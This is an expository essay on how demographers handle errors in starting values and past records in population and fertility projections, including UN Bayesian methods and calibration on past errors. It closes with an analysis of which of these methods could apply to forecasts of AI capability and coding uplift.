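In *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, Stoto (1983) subtracted the true average growth rate from each projected one, which measured the error in growth and excluded any error in the starting count. Projections that the UN made for the same region in the same year tended to share an error. For developed regions, this shared error had a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points a year. Stoto calls it the "jump-off error", although it is an error in projected growth, not in the starting population.

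To see how much the starting population contributed, the National Research Council panel recalculated the errors as if every projection had begun from the correct total.

| Years ahead | Average error | Average error with the correct starting total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 15.6% |

The correction removes half the error at five years but less than a tenth at 30 years. It changes only the total, so it can't fix a count that missed one age group more than others. It made the projection worse in about a third of cases, which can happen when a starting error and a growth error had partly cancelled each other.

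The panel also found that errors in the starting population usually come with errors in the estimates of current birth and death rates, which are starting values too. Estimates of the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life, were off by an average of 0.34 children in the first period of a projection. Five years later the average error was 0.43, so most of the error was there from the start.

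A 2010 comparison of the UN's 1995 projections for 212 countries with the populations reported for 2005 likewise found that errors in growth mattered more than errors in the starting population. The 2005 population fell between the UN's low and high projections in only about 20% of the countries. Those projections start from the same count and differ mainly in assumed fertility, so after ten years they differ mainly in the number of young children. They don't allow for an error in the starting count or for unexpected migration.

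The same comparison suggests a simple replacement, which is to divide and multiply the central projection by a factor k to get a range. To include 95% of outcomes after ten years, k has to be about 1.11 for a country of a billion people and 1.45 for one of 100,000. For the smaller country, a central projection of 100,000 gives a range of 69,000 to 145,000. In July 2014 the UN issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries. *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015) describes them as quantifying uncertainty about future fertility and mortality.

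Starting errors matter much less for the world as a whole, because errors for different countries partly cancel. The National Research Council panel assumed a standard deviation of 0.33% for the world count. Adding this to its forecast left the upper end of the 95% interval for 2050 unchanged at 10.49 billion. The age of the starting data made more difference. The UN had projected from 1995, not 2000, and allowing for those five extra years had already raised the upper end from 10.29 billion to 10.49 billion.

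### Prediction intervals from past errors

The factor k gives an interval based on past errors. The forecaster measures how far earlier forecasts missed and assumes that new ones will miss by similar amounts, instead of estimating each source of uncertainty. Misses measured against revised figures include the effect of wrong starting counts, but not any error that the revised figures share with the original ones.

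*Time Series Based Errors and Empirical Errors in Fertility Forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004) compares intervals from statistical models with the errors of official fertility forecasts in four Nordic countries. *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors* (Duerst, Schöley and colleagues, 2024) uses past errors to correct a new forecast of Finland's total fertility rate, which had fallen to a record low of 1.26 in 2023.

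Their main forecasting model assumes that women will gradually stop postponing births. Postponement lowers the fertility rate while it lasts, so the model predicts a recovery. To measure the error in such forecasts, they ran the model on past data from Finland, Sweden and Norway. Each run used 30 years of records to forecast the years that followed, up to 47 years for Finland and Sweden and 15 for Norway. For each forecast year, they calculated the error as the logarithm of the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate.

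They then fitted a distribution to these errors. The distribution can be lopsided, which matters because the model had usually predicted too high a rate. Its spread can grow but not shrink as the forecast extends further ahead.

The last step adjusts 5,000 simulated paths of future fertility. For each year, a path keeps its rank among the 5,000 but takes a new value from the distribution based on past errors. For example, a path at the 90th percentile in 2050 moves to the 90th percentile of the new distribution for 2050. Other researchers can use the resulting complete paths in models of pensions or social security, where a list of upper and lower limits would not be enough.

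| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Median fertility rate in 2070 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| 95% interval in 2070 | 1.20 to 2.03 | about 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Past outcomes inside the 95% intervals | 73% | 91% |
| Average width of those intervals | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The adjusted intervals contained more of the past outcomes even though they were narrower on average. The original intervals were too narrow in the first years and then widened too fast. The adjusted ones started wider and widened more slowly.

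However, the test against past outcomes was not very independent. For Finland and Sweden, it covered 1976 to 2022, and the errors used for the adjustment came from forecasts for almost the same years, 1974 to 2020 and 1975 to 2021. The method would therefore probably achieve less than 91% on new data. Because the forecast periods overlap, the errors for the most distant years also come from little more than one stretch of history in each of two countries.

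The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, in direction as well as size. Duerst and colleagues say they expect the model to keep overpredicting. If Finnish fertility recovers as the unadjusted model predicts, the adjustment will have moved the median the wrong way.

The choice of which past errors to use can matter greatly. In Stoto's American data, projections starting in 1945 or 1950 were all too low because forecasters had not anticipated the baby boom, and those starting from 1955 to 1970 were all too high because forecasters expected it to last. The shared growth errors had a standard deviation of 0.50 points a year, nearly twice the 0.27 for the UN's developed regions. Stoto considered the American record too short to rely on and used the UN figure for the American intervals.

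The National Research Council panel had a similar problem with its intervals, which it based on errors since 1970. Fifty years ahead, the upper end of its 95% interval for the United States was 15% above the central forecast, compared with 37% in an earlier forecast based on data from the whole twentieth century. For Finland, the upper end was 31% above the central forecast, compared with 40% when birth and death records going back to the eighteenth century were used. The panel concluded that recent decades had been unusually calm in both countries. To partly correct for this, it gave each country's own errors a weight of 85% and the average for its region a weight of 15%. This widened the American interval, but it was still much narrower than the one based on the whole century.

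## How fertility projections treat uncertain records of the past

A projection can also start from the wrong birth rate, and for most countries the past rate is uncertain. The UN's first official probabilistic projections allowed for uncertainty about future fertility but treated the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. Treating them as exact is reasonable for the 80 countries with at least 30 years of birth registration. The other 120 or so depend largely on surveys and censuses, which often conflict. Liu and Raftery (2020), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values in Probabilistic Projections*, extended the UN's method to include uncertainty about past fertility.

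Nigeria shows how much estimates of past fertility can change. The UN's 2008 revision put the country's total fertility rate at 5.67 children per woman for 2000–2005 and 5.32 for 2005–2010, a fall of 0.35. The 2015 revision put the figures at 6.05 and 5.91, a fall of 0.14. The older estimates were too low and fell too fast. A forecaster who extended them by one more period would have predicted 4.97 for 2010–2015, when the later estimate was 5.74. The starting level accounts for 0.59 of that 0.77 error, and the trend for 0.18.

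### The three phases of fertility decline

The UN's method comes from Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*. They divide a country's history into a phase of high fertility, a phase of decline and a phase of low fertility. During the decline, the rate changes from one five-year period to the next by

f(next) = f(now) − g(f(now)) + ε.

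Here f is the total fertility rate, g is the expected fall in that rate and ε is a random departure from the expected fall. The expected fall depends on the current rate. Fertility usually falls fastest soon after the decline begins, then more slowly as it nears two children per woman. Five numbers describe this pattern for each country. One sets the fastest pace of decline, and the other four determine the fertility levels at which the decline speeds up and slows down.

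A country enters the last phase when its fertility has dropped below 2 and then risen twice in a row. By 2023, 39 countries or areas had done so, according to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). From then on, fertility fluctuates around a long-run level μ:

f(next) = μ + r × (f(now) − μ) + ε,

where r is between 0 and 1. An error in the starting rate therefore fades. If r were 0.8, a starting error of 0.2 children would shrink to 0.08 after 20 years. Its effect on the projected population would last longer, because the forecast would already include too many or too few births.

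Many countries have only just begun their fertility decline, so their own data give little indication of how fast it will go. The model is *hierarchical*, which means it treats each country's numbers as draws from a worldwide distribution and estimates both together. The estimates for countries with little data therefore also use information from the rest.

Suppose fertility typically falls by 0.4 children per period at a given fertility level, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across countries. One country's own data suggest a fall of 0.2. If that figure has a standard error of 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.36, close to the world average. If the standard error is 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.24, close to the country's own figure.

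### A bias and a random error for each kind of record

Liu and Raftery added a level to this model for the records themselves:

y | f ~ N(f + δ, ρ²).

The true rate f is now unknown, and y is the rate that a particular survey, census or register gives. The equation means that y follows a bell curve centred on f + δ, with a standard deviation of ρ. The bias, δ, is how far that kind of record tends to be too high or too low, and ρ is the size of its random error. Both depend on the source of the data and the method used to turn them into a fertility rate.

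Liu and Raftery estimate bias by comparing each country's records with the UN's official estimates. They subtract the UN's figure for the same date from each record, then fit a linear regression that predicts these differences from the record's source and method. The prediction is their estimate of the bias. To find ρ, they fit a second regression to the absolute values of the remaining differences, multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. This factor converts the average absolute error of a bell curve into its standard deviation.

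They assume that the UN's estimates contain errors but are not systematically too high or too low. They argue that the UN's analysts knew the faults of each source and tried to correct for them. Any single source would be a worse reference. Even the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an international programme that is among the most reliable sources for countries without good registers, have greatly underestimated fertility in some African countries.

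The results depend heavily on this assumption. If the UN's figures for a country were 0.3 children too low throughout, every source's bias would appear 0.3 higher than it is. Correcting for this apparent bias would make the final estimates 0.3 too low, without widening the intervals.

### Projecting from many possible pasts

Once the biases and error sizes are fixed, a computer program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to search for past fertility rates that fit both the corrected records and the usual pattern of decline. This method draws combinations of values for the unknowns, and it draws more probable combinations more often. The model has about 3,600 unknowns, and Liu and Raftery kept 3,000 combinations. Each combination contains a possible fertility history for every country since 1950 and the numbers that describe each country's fertility decline.

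To make a projection, the program picks one combination and continues each country's history from its last value. It repeats this many times, so each country's forecasts start from many different present fertility rates. In the UN's earlier method, all of a country's forecasts started from the same rate.

The forecasts keep each starting level paired with the pace of change that goes with it, as Moss's joint fit of METR's data does. If fertility declines slowly in a possible history and is still high at the end, the forecasts that continue that history will tend to fall slowly too.

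The program also applies the rule for when the fertility decline ends to each history separately. A country with unclear records may therefore have entered the last phase in some histories while its fertility is still declining in others.

### Nigeria's conflicting records

Nigeria has no long-running, comprehensive birth register. Liu and Raftery had 128 Nigerian fertility estimates, from 14 combinations of source and method. Direct estimates use women's reported births. Indirect estimates infer birth rates from less detailed answers, such as how many children a woman has ever had. Cohort estimates follow women born in the same period. The table shows six of the combinations, with errors measured in children per woman.

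| Source and method | Number of figures | Estimated bias | Random error (ρ) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, direct | 28 | +0.11 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Census, direct | 2 | −0.43 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| UNICEF household surveys, direct | 2 | −0.33 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Other surveys, cohort | 8 | −1.06 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Malaria surveys, indirect | 30 | +0.75 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| UNICEF household surveys, indirect | 15 | +0.20 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

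After the correction for bias, a figure's weight depends only on ρ. One direct DHS figure counts as much as about 13 indirect figures from the UNICEF surveys. The cohort figures are too low by more than one child on average, but they are so consistent that each counts as much as seven or eight of those indirect figures. A large bias does little harm if the forecaster knows its size, but knowing its size again depends on the reference.

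Some of these bias estimates are based on very few figures. The two direct census figures agreed with the UN's on average, but their estimated bias is −0.43 because the regression estimates one effect for each source and one for each method. The other census figures and the other direct estimates therefore also affect the result.

The random errors are much larger than sampling alone would produce. For the Nigerian DHS, Liu and Raftery's estimated errors were four to five times the standard errors calculated from the surveys' design. Sampling therefore accounts for only about 5% of the error variance, and a forecaster who used the published standard errors would leave out the rest.

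*Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery, 2023) uses Nigeria as an example of estimating past fertility. The median estimate for 1979 is 6.74 children per woman, with a 95% interval from 6.59 to 6.88. For 2019 it is 5.19, with an interval from 4.82 to 5.78, which is more than three times as wide. These figures are approximate because they come from a demonstration run that was too short to converge fully.

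Fertility in recent years is harder to estimate because fewer records cover it. Surveys ask women about births in earlier years, so records for a given year keep accumulating long afterwards. Liu and Raftery measured the effect by generating 1,000 artificial sets of Nigerian records from fertility histories they had chosen. The estimates missed the true rate by an average of 0.10 children per woman for 2005–2010 and 0.20 for 2010–2015, the period from which the projection starts. Overall, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95.1% of the time. But the artificial records matched the method's own assumptions, so this test checks the calculation, not whether the UN's figures are a fair reference.

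Accounting for uncertainty about past fertility changed the projection for Nigeria only moderately. The median projection to 2100 stayed close to the UN's, as expected when the UN's estimates are the reference, and the intervals widened somewhat. Projections hardly changed for countries with good registers, mostly in Europe and North America.

### How often the intervals contained the later figures

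To test the method, Liu and Raftery forecast fertility in 201 countries for 2005–2010 and 2010–2015 as if from 2005, then compared the results with the UN's 2015 revision. They left out all records from after 2005, along with earlier figures from any study that ended after that year, and used the UN's 2008 revision as the reference.

The new method helped almost entirely by making the forecast intervals more realistic. Its 95% intervals contained 92.1% of the later figures, compared with 80.1% for the old method, and its 80% intervals contained 77.8%, compared with 64.0%. The average error of the central forecasts fell only slightly, from 0.250 children to 0.242.

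By a rough calculation, the old method's 95% intervals left out more than half of the true variance in forecast errors. They contained only 80.1% of outcomes. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.5, and the true variance was 2.3 times the assumed one. By the same calculation, the 80% intervals left out about half of the variance.

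The old method's apparent accuracy depended on which revision served as the truth. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals for 2005–2010.

| UN revision used as the truth | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 2010 | 89.8% | 97.4% |
| 2012 | 79.9% | 95.4% |
| 2015 | 78.6% | 92.1% |
| 2017 | 78.4% | 92.4% |

The old method's intervals seemed too wide when tested against the 2008 revision, which had also supplied the method's starting values. They proved too narrow only after the UN revised its estimates of past fertility. A test can't reveal an error that the forecast shares with the data used to judge it, a problem the National Research Council panel also described for census counts.

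The new method's coverage is good overall, but its misses are lopsided. About 10% of outcomes should fall above an 80% interval and 10% below it. For 2005–2010, 20.9% fell above and only 1.0% below, and for 2010–2015 the shares were 17.8% and 4.7%. One possible reason is that the 2008 reference was too low in many countries, as it was in Nigeria, which would have made the estimated biases wrong in the same direction. Another is that fertility may have fallen more slowly than the model predicted. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case wider intervals only partly make up for a central forecast that is too low.

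### Annual data and correlated errors

The UN projects fertility with bayesTFR, a free package for the statistical language R. In 2023 Liu and colleagues described a major update that includes the new layer and can work with single years instead of five-year periods.

Annual data exposed a problem with the random departures. Over five-year periods, the model could treat them as independent. From one year to the next, their correlation was about 0.7 in some major countries, so a year of unusually slow decline tended to follow another. The update therefore carries part of each year's departure into the next:

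departure(next year) = φ × departure(this year) + new shock.

With φ at 0.7, departures accumulate instead of cancelling out. The long-run spread of the fertility rate is about 2.4 times as wide as it would be if yearly departures of the same typical size were independent.

The change also affected the estimate of the present. For Nigeria, the annual version without correlated departures projected a faster decline than the five-year version. Adding the correlation slowed the decline but lowered the estimated rate for 2020 to well below the UN's figure. The estimated yearly shocks had become very small, with a standard deviation below 0.02 children, or about half the usual yearly variation in stable, low-fertility countries. Liu and colleagues suspected that the data had been smoothed too much. They set a minimum of 0.04 for the parameter that controls the size of the shocks, which raised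 the median and widened the intervals. The estimates then agreed better with the raw records and the UN's figures.

When a forecaster estimates the past and the trend together, the starting value depends partly on assumptions about the trend. A model that allows little variation from year to year keeps its estimate of the present close to the expected path, even if recent records depart from that path.

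The added layer could overstate uncertainty in countries with excellent registers. Switzerland's projection became noticeably wider in the annual version because the program compared accurate yearly records with a reference interpolated from five-year averages. Liu and colleagues therefore let users declare a country's register unbiased, which sets its bias to zero and its random error close to zero, and they recommend this for 27 countries. With that setting, the Swiss projection was almost the same as the old one.

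When a group contains only a few records, the program can underestimate their random error. Three indirect figures from one group of Nigerian surveys happened to lie very close to the UN's estimates, so the program gave them a random error of only 0.09 children, which Liu and colleagues consider too small. Removing the three figures changed the estimates of past fertility, especially around 1979. They suggest estimating biases for many countries together, which would make the results less sensitive to a few records.

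### What the UN uses now

The UN adopted the added layer for its projections in 2022 and kept it for the 2024 revision. The UN Population Division also uses it to estimate each country's fertility from 1950 to 2023, taking the median of 2,000 simulated histories.

The UN's version also accounts for how many years back women had to remember, what share of births the register captured and how many children were enrolled in school. This partly addresses a limit that Liu and Raftery acknowledged in their method, which assumes that each source's bias and error stay constant over time. They also left out China, where many families hid births during the one-child policy, and suggested using school enrolment to correct the figures.

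The UN's analysts still use some judgement. They choose the reference, which is either the previous revision or a source they consider unbiased. If they use the previous revision, a systematic error in it can carry over into the next one. For some countries, they also adjust the estimates to match later census counts of people born in each period.

The layer covers only the total fertility rate, not errors in the jump-off population or in the ages at which women have children. Liu and Raftery left out the ages because many countries' records of them are poor, and they expected the ages to have a much smaller effect than the number of births. They expected uncertainty about past fertility to matter greatly for sub-Saharan Africa, where small differences in birth rates compound over generations. Before the layer was added, the UN's 80% interval for the region's population in 2100 was already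 3.4 to 4.8 billion.

Fertility projections often start from estimated rates because data for the most recent years are missing. Of the 236 countries and areas with at least 1,000 people, only 41 had fertility rates or birth counts for 2023 when the UN prepared its 2024 revision. For most of the others, the model extended the trend from earlier records to the year the projection began.

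## Which methods from population forecasting carry over to AI

AI forecasters also work from conflicting and incomplete records, so the demographers' methods for handling measurement error seem likely to help. No published study appears to have applied these methods to an AI forecast, so the comparison here is an inference from how the methods work and what data AI evaluators collect.

Some recent work borrows from population studies for other purposes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats running copies of AI systems as a population whose revenue pays for more copies. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) proposes human population growth as a pattern for the growth of AI. The closest comparison is in a blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which compares the UN's birth-rate projections with AI forecasts but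 concerns the shape of trends rather than errors in the starting value.

| Method | What it needs | What AI evaluators have |
|---|---|---|
| Separating starting error from growth error | A rule for carrying errors forward, and separate records of level and growth | A rule for chips but not for capability, and one set of scores for both level and growth |
| Modelling the bias of each source | Several sources for the same quantity, and a trusted reference | One dominant programme and no reference |
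| Borrowing strength across series | Many comparable series that are partly independent | Many systems and tasks, but few developers |
| Building intervals from past errors | Decades of forecasts with known outcomes | Less than two years of outcomes, mostly with errors in one direction |

### Separating an error in the start from an error in growth

The variance formula for a trend forecast works for any growing quantity, but finding the numbers to put into it is hard. This is easier for demographers because next year's population equals this year's, plus births and arrivals, minus deaths and departures. They can use this accounting identity to work out which errors last. In countries with good records, they also get births from a register and population from a census, which gives them partly separate evidence on growth and level.

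AI capability has no such identity, because next year's best system is not this year's plus some additions. Evaluators test each new system separately, so an error specific to Opus 4.6 need not affect the estimate for its successor, although an error in METR's tasks will. Evaluators also calculate growth from the same scores they use to estimate the current level, so errors in the two are hard to separate without fitting both together, as Moss does.

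One part of the demographers' analysis carries over directly to AI. A percentage error distorts estimated growth only if the error changes over time, as it does in a drifting census. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it uses Anthropic's staff surveys, and thinks the exaggeration in them would have to increase significantly to matter.

A modest increase in how much staff overstate uplift would be enough to account for the whole difference between the 3.5-month doubling time the forecasters got from the surveys and the 5 months Kokotajlo chose. Suppose the excess of uplift over 1 really doubles every 5 months, or 2.4 times a year. If staff overstate that excess by a factor of 1.5 in one survey and by a factor of 3 a year later, their answers will show 3.4 doublings in that year, or one every 3.5 months.

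Installed computing power is the exception because it does follow an accounting identity. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, a forecaster counts 22 million, and the true total grows 2.5-fold a year. If the forecaster adds correct figures for future sales to that count, the error falls from 10% to 4% after one year and to under 2% after two. If the forecaster instead multiplies the count by 2.5 each year, the error stays at 10%. Adding sales is therefore the better method when the main uncertainty is the present stock, as it is for China, though the forecast can still be wrong if the figures for future sales are wrong.

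Populations also change slowly, so a small percentage error in the starting count can equal years of growth. In a country that grows by 1% a year, a 3% error equals three years of growth. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, yet that range equals only 16 months of growth. But most of the people in a fifteen-year population forecast are already alive when the forecaster makes it, whereas most of the AI systems in even a two-year forecast do not exist yet.

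### Estimating the bias of each source

Liu and Raftery could estimate the bias of Nigeria's surveys because they had many overlapping records and the UN's estimates as a reference. Demographers can also check such methods against reliable birth registers in other countries.

Forecasters need the reference to estimate each source's bias. If two evaluators test the same AI systems, a forecaster without a reference can estimate how much higher one evaluator's results are than the other's, but not how far both are from the truth. The scores would fit equally well if every source's bias were one doubling higher and every true value one doubling lower.

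AI evaluators have no reference of this kind and few overlapping sources. METR dominates the public record that Costa audited. Costa squares each source's share of the results and adds up the squares, which gives 0.542. Dividing 1 by that gives an effective number of 1.85 sources, so the audit's 16 sources are about as diverse as two equal ones. Costa concludes that the field lacks overlapping long-running programmes from which anyone could estimate each programme's bias.

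METR's assessment of Anthropic may be the best-informed measurement of how much AI speeds up research, but it can't do for AI forecasts what a birth register does for population forecasts. Anthropic's cuts limit it, and METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

AI measurements don't get corrected over time as population counts do. Nigeria's 1991 census could correct earlier estimates because most of the people they covered were still there to be counted. But leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Evaluators then move on to harder tests, and nobody learns how wrong the old scores were.

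METR's early-2025 experiment comes closest to measuring a bias, because it compared developers' beliefs with their recorded times. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20%, when it had added 19%. A forecaster could use this result to correct the uplift of 4 from Anthropic's staff in two ways. The first is to subtract the developers' error of about 40 percentage points from the 75% time saving that an uplift of 4 implies, which leaves a saving of 35%, or an uplift of 1.5. The second is to divide 4 by 1.5, because the developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, which gives an uplift of 2.7. Under the uplift formula, the wait for an Automated Coder is 26 months with the first correction and 18 months with the second. The experiment doesn't establish which correction is right, and its developers weren't Anthropic's staff and used much weaker AI.

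### Pooling three readings of coding uplift

Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift drew on figures of about 1.2 from METR's experiment, 1.7 from Greenblatt and 4 from Anthropic's staff. One way to pool them is to average log₂(uplift − 1), which Kokotajlo assumes grows steadily.

| Reading | Uplift − 1 | log₂(uplift − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −2.32 |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.58 |

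The average is −0.42. Since 2 to the power −0.42 is 0.75, the pooled uplift is 1 + 0.75, or 1.75. The standard deviation of the three readings is about two doublings, or ten months at five months per doubling. Starting from 1.75, uplift would reach Kokotajlo's target of 20 in 23 months.

If the three errors were independent, the average would be more precise than any one reading, with a standard error of 1.1 doublings, or under six months. But three readings are too few for a reliable standard deviation. Once the calculation allows for that, the 95% interval for the pooled uplift runs from 1.03 to 23, and a forecaster who uses a narrower range is relying on other knowledge. The upper end is above the level at which Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder, so these readings alone could not rule out that one already exists.

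Averaging also leaves untouched any error that the sources share. Let E be the standard deviation of each source's own error and B that of the shared bias, both in doublings. The average of n readings then has

variance = B² + E²/n.

With E at 2 and B at 1, three readings give a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings and thirty give 1.06. Adding more readings cannot bring it below 1. The spread of the readings is evidence about E but not about B. For example, all three sources might leave out the time people later spend repairing AI-written code. If this omission doubled the excess uplift in every reading, all three logarithms would be one too high and their spread would be the same.

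The result therefore depends on the bias the forecaster assumes for each source. The estimate of 4 from Anthropic's staff falls to about 2 if they reported speed instead of value. The estimate of 1.2 from METR's experiment rises to 1.5 if the developers held back a fifth of their work, which AI could have done almost instantly.

| Assumption | Pooled uplift | Standard deviation | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
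|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1.75 | 2.0 doublings | 23 months |
| Staff's 4 should be 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 doublings | 26 months |
| Experiment's 1.2 should be 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 doublings | 21 months |
| Both of these corrections | 1.7 | 0.5 doublings | 24 months |
| All three readings double the excess | 1.4 | 2.0 doublings | 28 months |
| No bias, but readings moved forward to mid-August 2026 | 2.4 | 1.7 doublings | 19 months |

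Making both corrections barely changes the central estimate, but it cuts the standard deviation from ten months to less than three. This precision is illusory because it comes from choosing corrections that bring the sources together, and no data establish the size of either correction.

Newer estimates don't necessarily add much information. Including the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's employees gave in October would raise the pooled estimate from 1.75 to 2.5. But the fourfold estimate already in the pool also came from people at Anthropic, probably with a similar bias, and counting the two as independent would give the company's staff half the total weight.

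### Borrowing strength across developers

Fertility models fill gaps in one country's records with data from about 200 others, including 39 that had reached the model's last phase by 2023. AI has only a few leading developers, and none is known to have reached the Automated Coder milestone, so their records can't show how progress changes around or after that point.

A hierarchical model also has to estimate how much the series differ, because this determines how far it should pull each one towards the average. With 200 independent series, the estimated standard deviation is within about 10% of the true one. With five, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If the standard error of a company's growth estimate equals the estimated spread between companies, the model would give that company's own data a weight of 50%, but the right weight could be anywhere from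 26% to 89%.

AI developers are not independent cases, because they buy similar chips, adopt one another's methods and run their models on many of the same tests. If their departures from trend have a correlation of 0.5, five developers provide as much information about the average as 1.7 independent ones. Countries are not independent either, since Stoto found that those in the same region shared forecast errors, but demographers have far more countries to compare.

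In comparing Anthropic's acceleration with OpenAI's earlier jump, nostalgebraist was informally borrowing strength. Looking at another company's history was reasonable, but one earlier case is too little to estimate a probability from, so the argument remains a hypothesis about Anthropic.

Pooling works much better across systems and tasks, and evaluators already use it this way. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the version of METR's curve that has the same slope for every system, which predicted best in Barry's comparison. Pooling makes the estimate for a new system more stable, but it can't remove an error that all the tasks share.

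### Learning from past forecast errors

Past forecast errors are useful because they include the effects of things that nobody thought to put in the forecasting model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had the largest errors. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

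In forecasts made for a panel in August 2025, Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did. Todd predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Todd predicted 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, and systems reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but AI passed that in April. Todd's forecast of 6 hours looked on track.

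Todd counts three of five formal forecasts as correct within their stated intervals and two as misses that predicted much slower progress than occurred. Two of the three successes are forecasts for the end of 2026, so they could still fail. Even if all five results stand, they are compatible with intervals that contain the truth anywhere from 15 to 95% of the time, so they can't be used to determine how wide the next interval should be.

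A single cause explains much of the direction of the errors, so the direction is less informative than it looks. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that the forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Demographers call this problem assumption drag. Forecasters treat a real change in trend as a passing fluctuation and keep missing in the same direction until they accept the change.

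Todd had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025, and says later forecasts were more accurate. Correcting for the same bias again could make the next forecast worse. Suppose the old doubling time was 7 months and the new one is 4.3. A forecaster who assumed a growth rate halfway between the two would expect about 2.25 doublings in a year, but 2.8 would occur. If the forecaster then adopts the 4.3-month trend and adds that shortfall of 0.54 doublings, the new forecast implies a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the 4.3-month trend continues, that forecast will be about 45% too high after a year.

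Forecasters sometimes repeat an error for decades. The UN kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and energy forecasters kept expecting the same of solar power's growth. A correction for past bias would have helped both. Duerst and colleagues rely on errors persisting in the same way in Finland, but in Stoto's American data the errors changed sign in the 1950s. Eighteen months of AI forecasts can't show whether their errors will persist or change sign.

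Whether a forecast is too high or too low also depends on who made it and what it measured. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 20 points too low. The FrontierMath result partly reflects the starting value. The best score at the start was 2% without OpenAI's o3 and 24% with it, so counting o3 removed more than half of the rise left to predict.

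*AI 2027* erred in both directions. Its overall pace was somewhat too fast, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Judged by Naam's figures for real work, it greatly overestimated the length of the tasks AI can do. A forecaster who wants to correct for past bias has to use errors in the same quantity, which leaves even fewer errors to work from.

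Lifland's experience shows how a correction based on one past error can fail. An earlier model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland set a personal median of 2030 to allow for unknown problems. Lifland and colleagues explain that by August 2026, 2030 looked like the better forecast, so Lifland again chose a later date than the new model's, but by a smaller margin. Less than three months later, METR's findings about Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward.

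A stronger conclusion is that people state their intervals too narrowly, and some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on knowing the outcomes. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the true result. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an interval that contains the truth half the time has to be 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. That figure applies to Carlini's readers and may not hold for other forecasters, but it gives a reason to widen intervals without shifting their centre.

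Forecasters can collect more errors to study by running a fixed method on old data, as Duerst and colleagues did with decades of fertility records. They also left Denmark out of the data used for the adjustment so they could test the adjustment there. An AI forecaster could similarly leave out one developer. But the errors would still reflect very few changes in trend. A forecast from the start of 2024 that assumed time horizons would double every seven months would have been too low by a factor of about 4.4 two years later, because they were doubling every 4.3 months. Forecasts from any other month of 2024 would also have been too low, for the same reason.

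The length of the forecast is a further problem. The Finnish errors cover forecasts up to 47 years ahead. A benchmark that saturates within two years can't supply an error for a five-year forecast, and one-year errors are a poor guide to how fast later errors should grow. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two expert surveys held a year apart. Forecasters can see such revisions long before the outcomes, and large ones are a sign that the stated uncertainty may be too small.

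### What evaluators would have to record

Having different evaluators test the same systems would help most. Suppose two evaluators each measure time horizons with a random error of a factor of two either way (a standard deviation of about half a doubling). If both test the same eight systems and their errors are independent, they can estimate a constant difference between their results to within half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. To detect a modest difference in slope, they would need the 23 to 31 shared systems that Costa calculated for linking two tests. Neither comparison would reveal a bias that both evaluators share.

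The evaluators would also need some shared tasks, to tell whether their results differ because of the tasks or because of how they run them. Costa asks them to record the instructions and tools a system had, how much computing power it could use, and who or what judged its answers. Replacing an AI judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. For measuring how long people take on the tasks, Costa recommends defining who the participants are, giving them the same tools and time limits as the AI, and recording repeated attempts and exclusions.

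Measuring the same AI systems again could reveal some of the error in a forecast's starting values, as a later census does for population forecasts. For example, if METR ran Opus 4.6 on tasks of several weeks, it could find out where between 5 and 66 hours the system's time horizon lies, and therefore how wrong the published starting value was. METR would have to do this while the system is still available.

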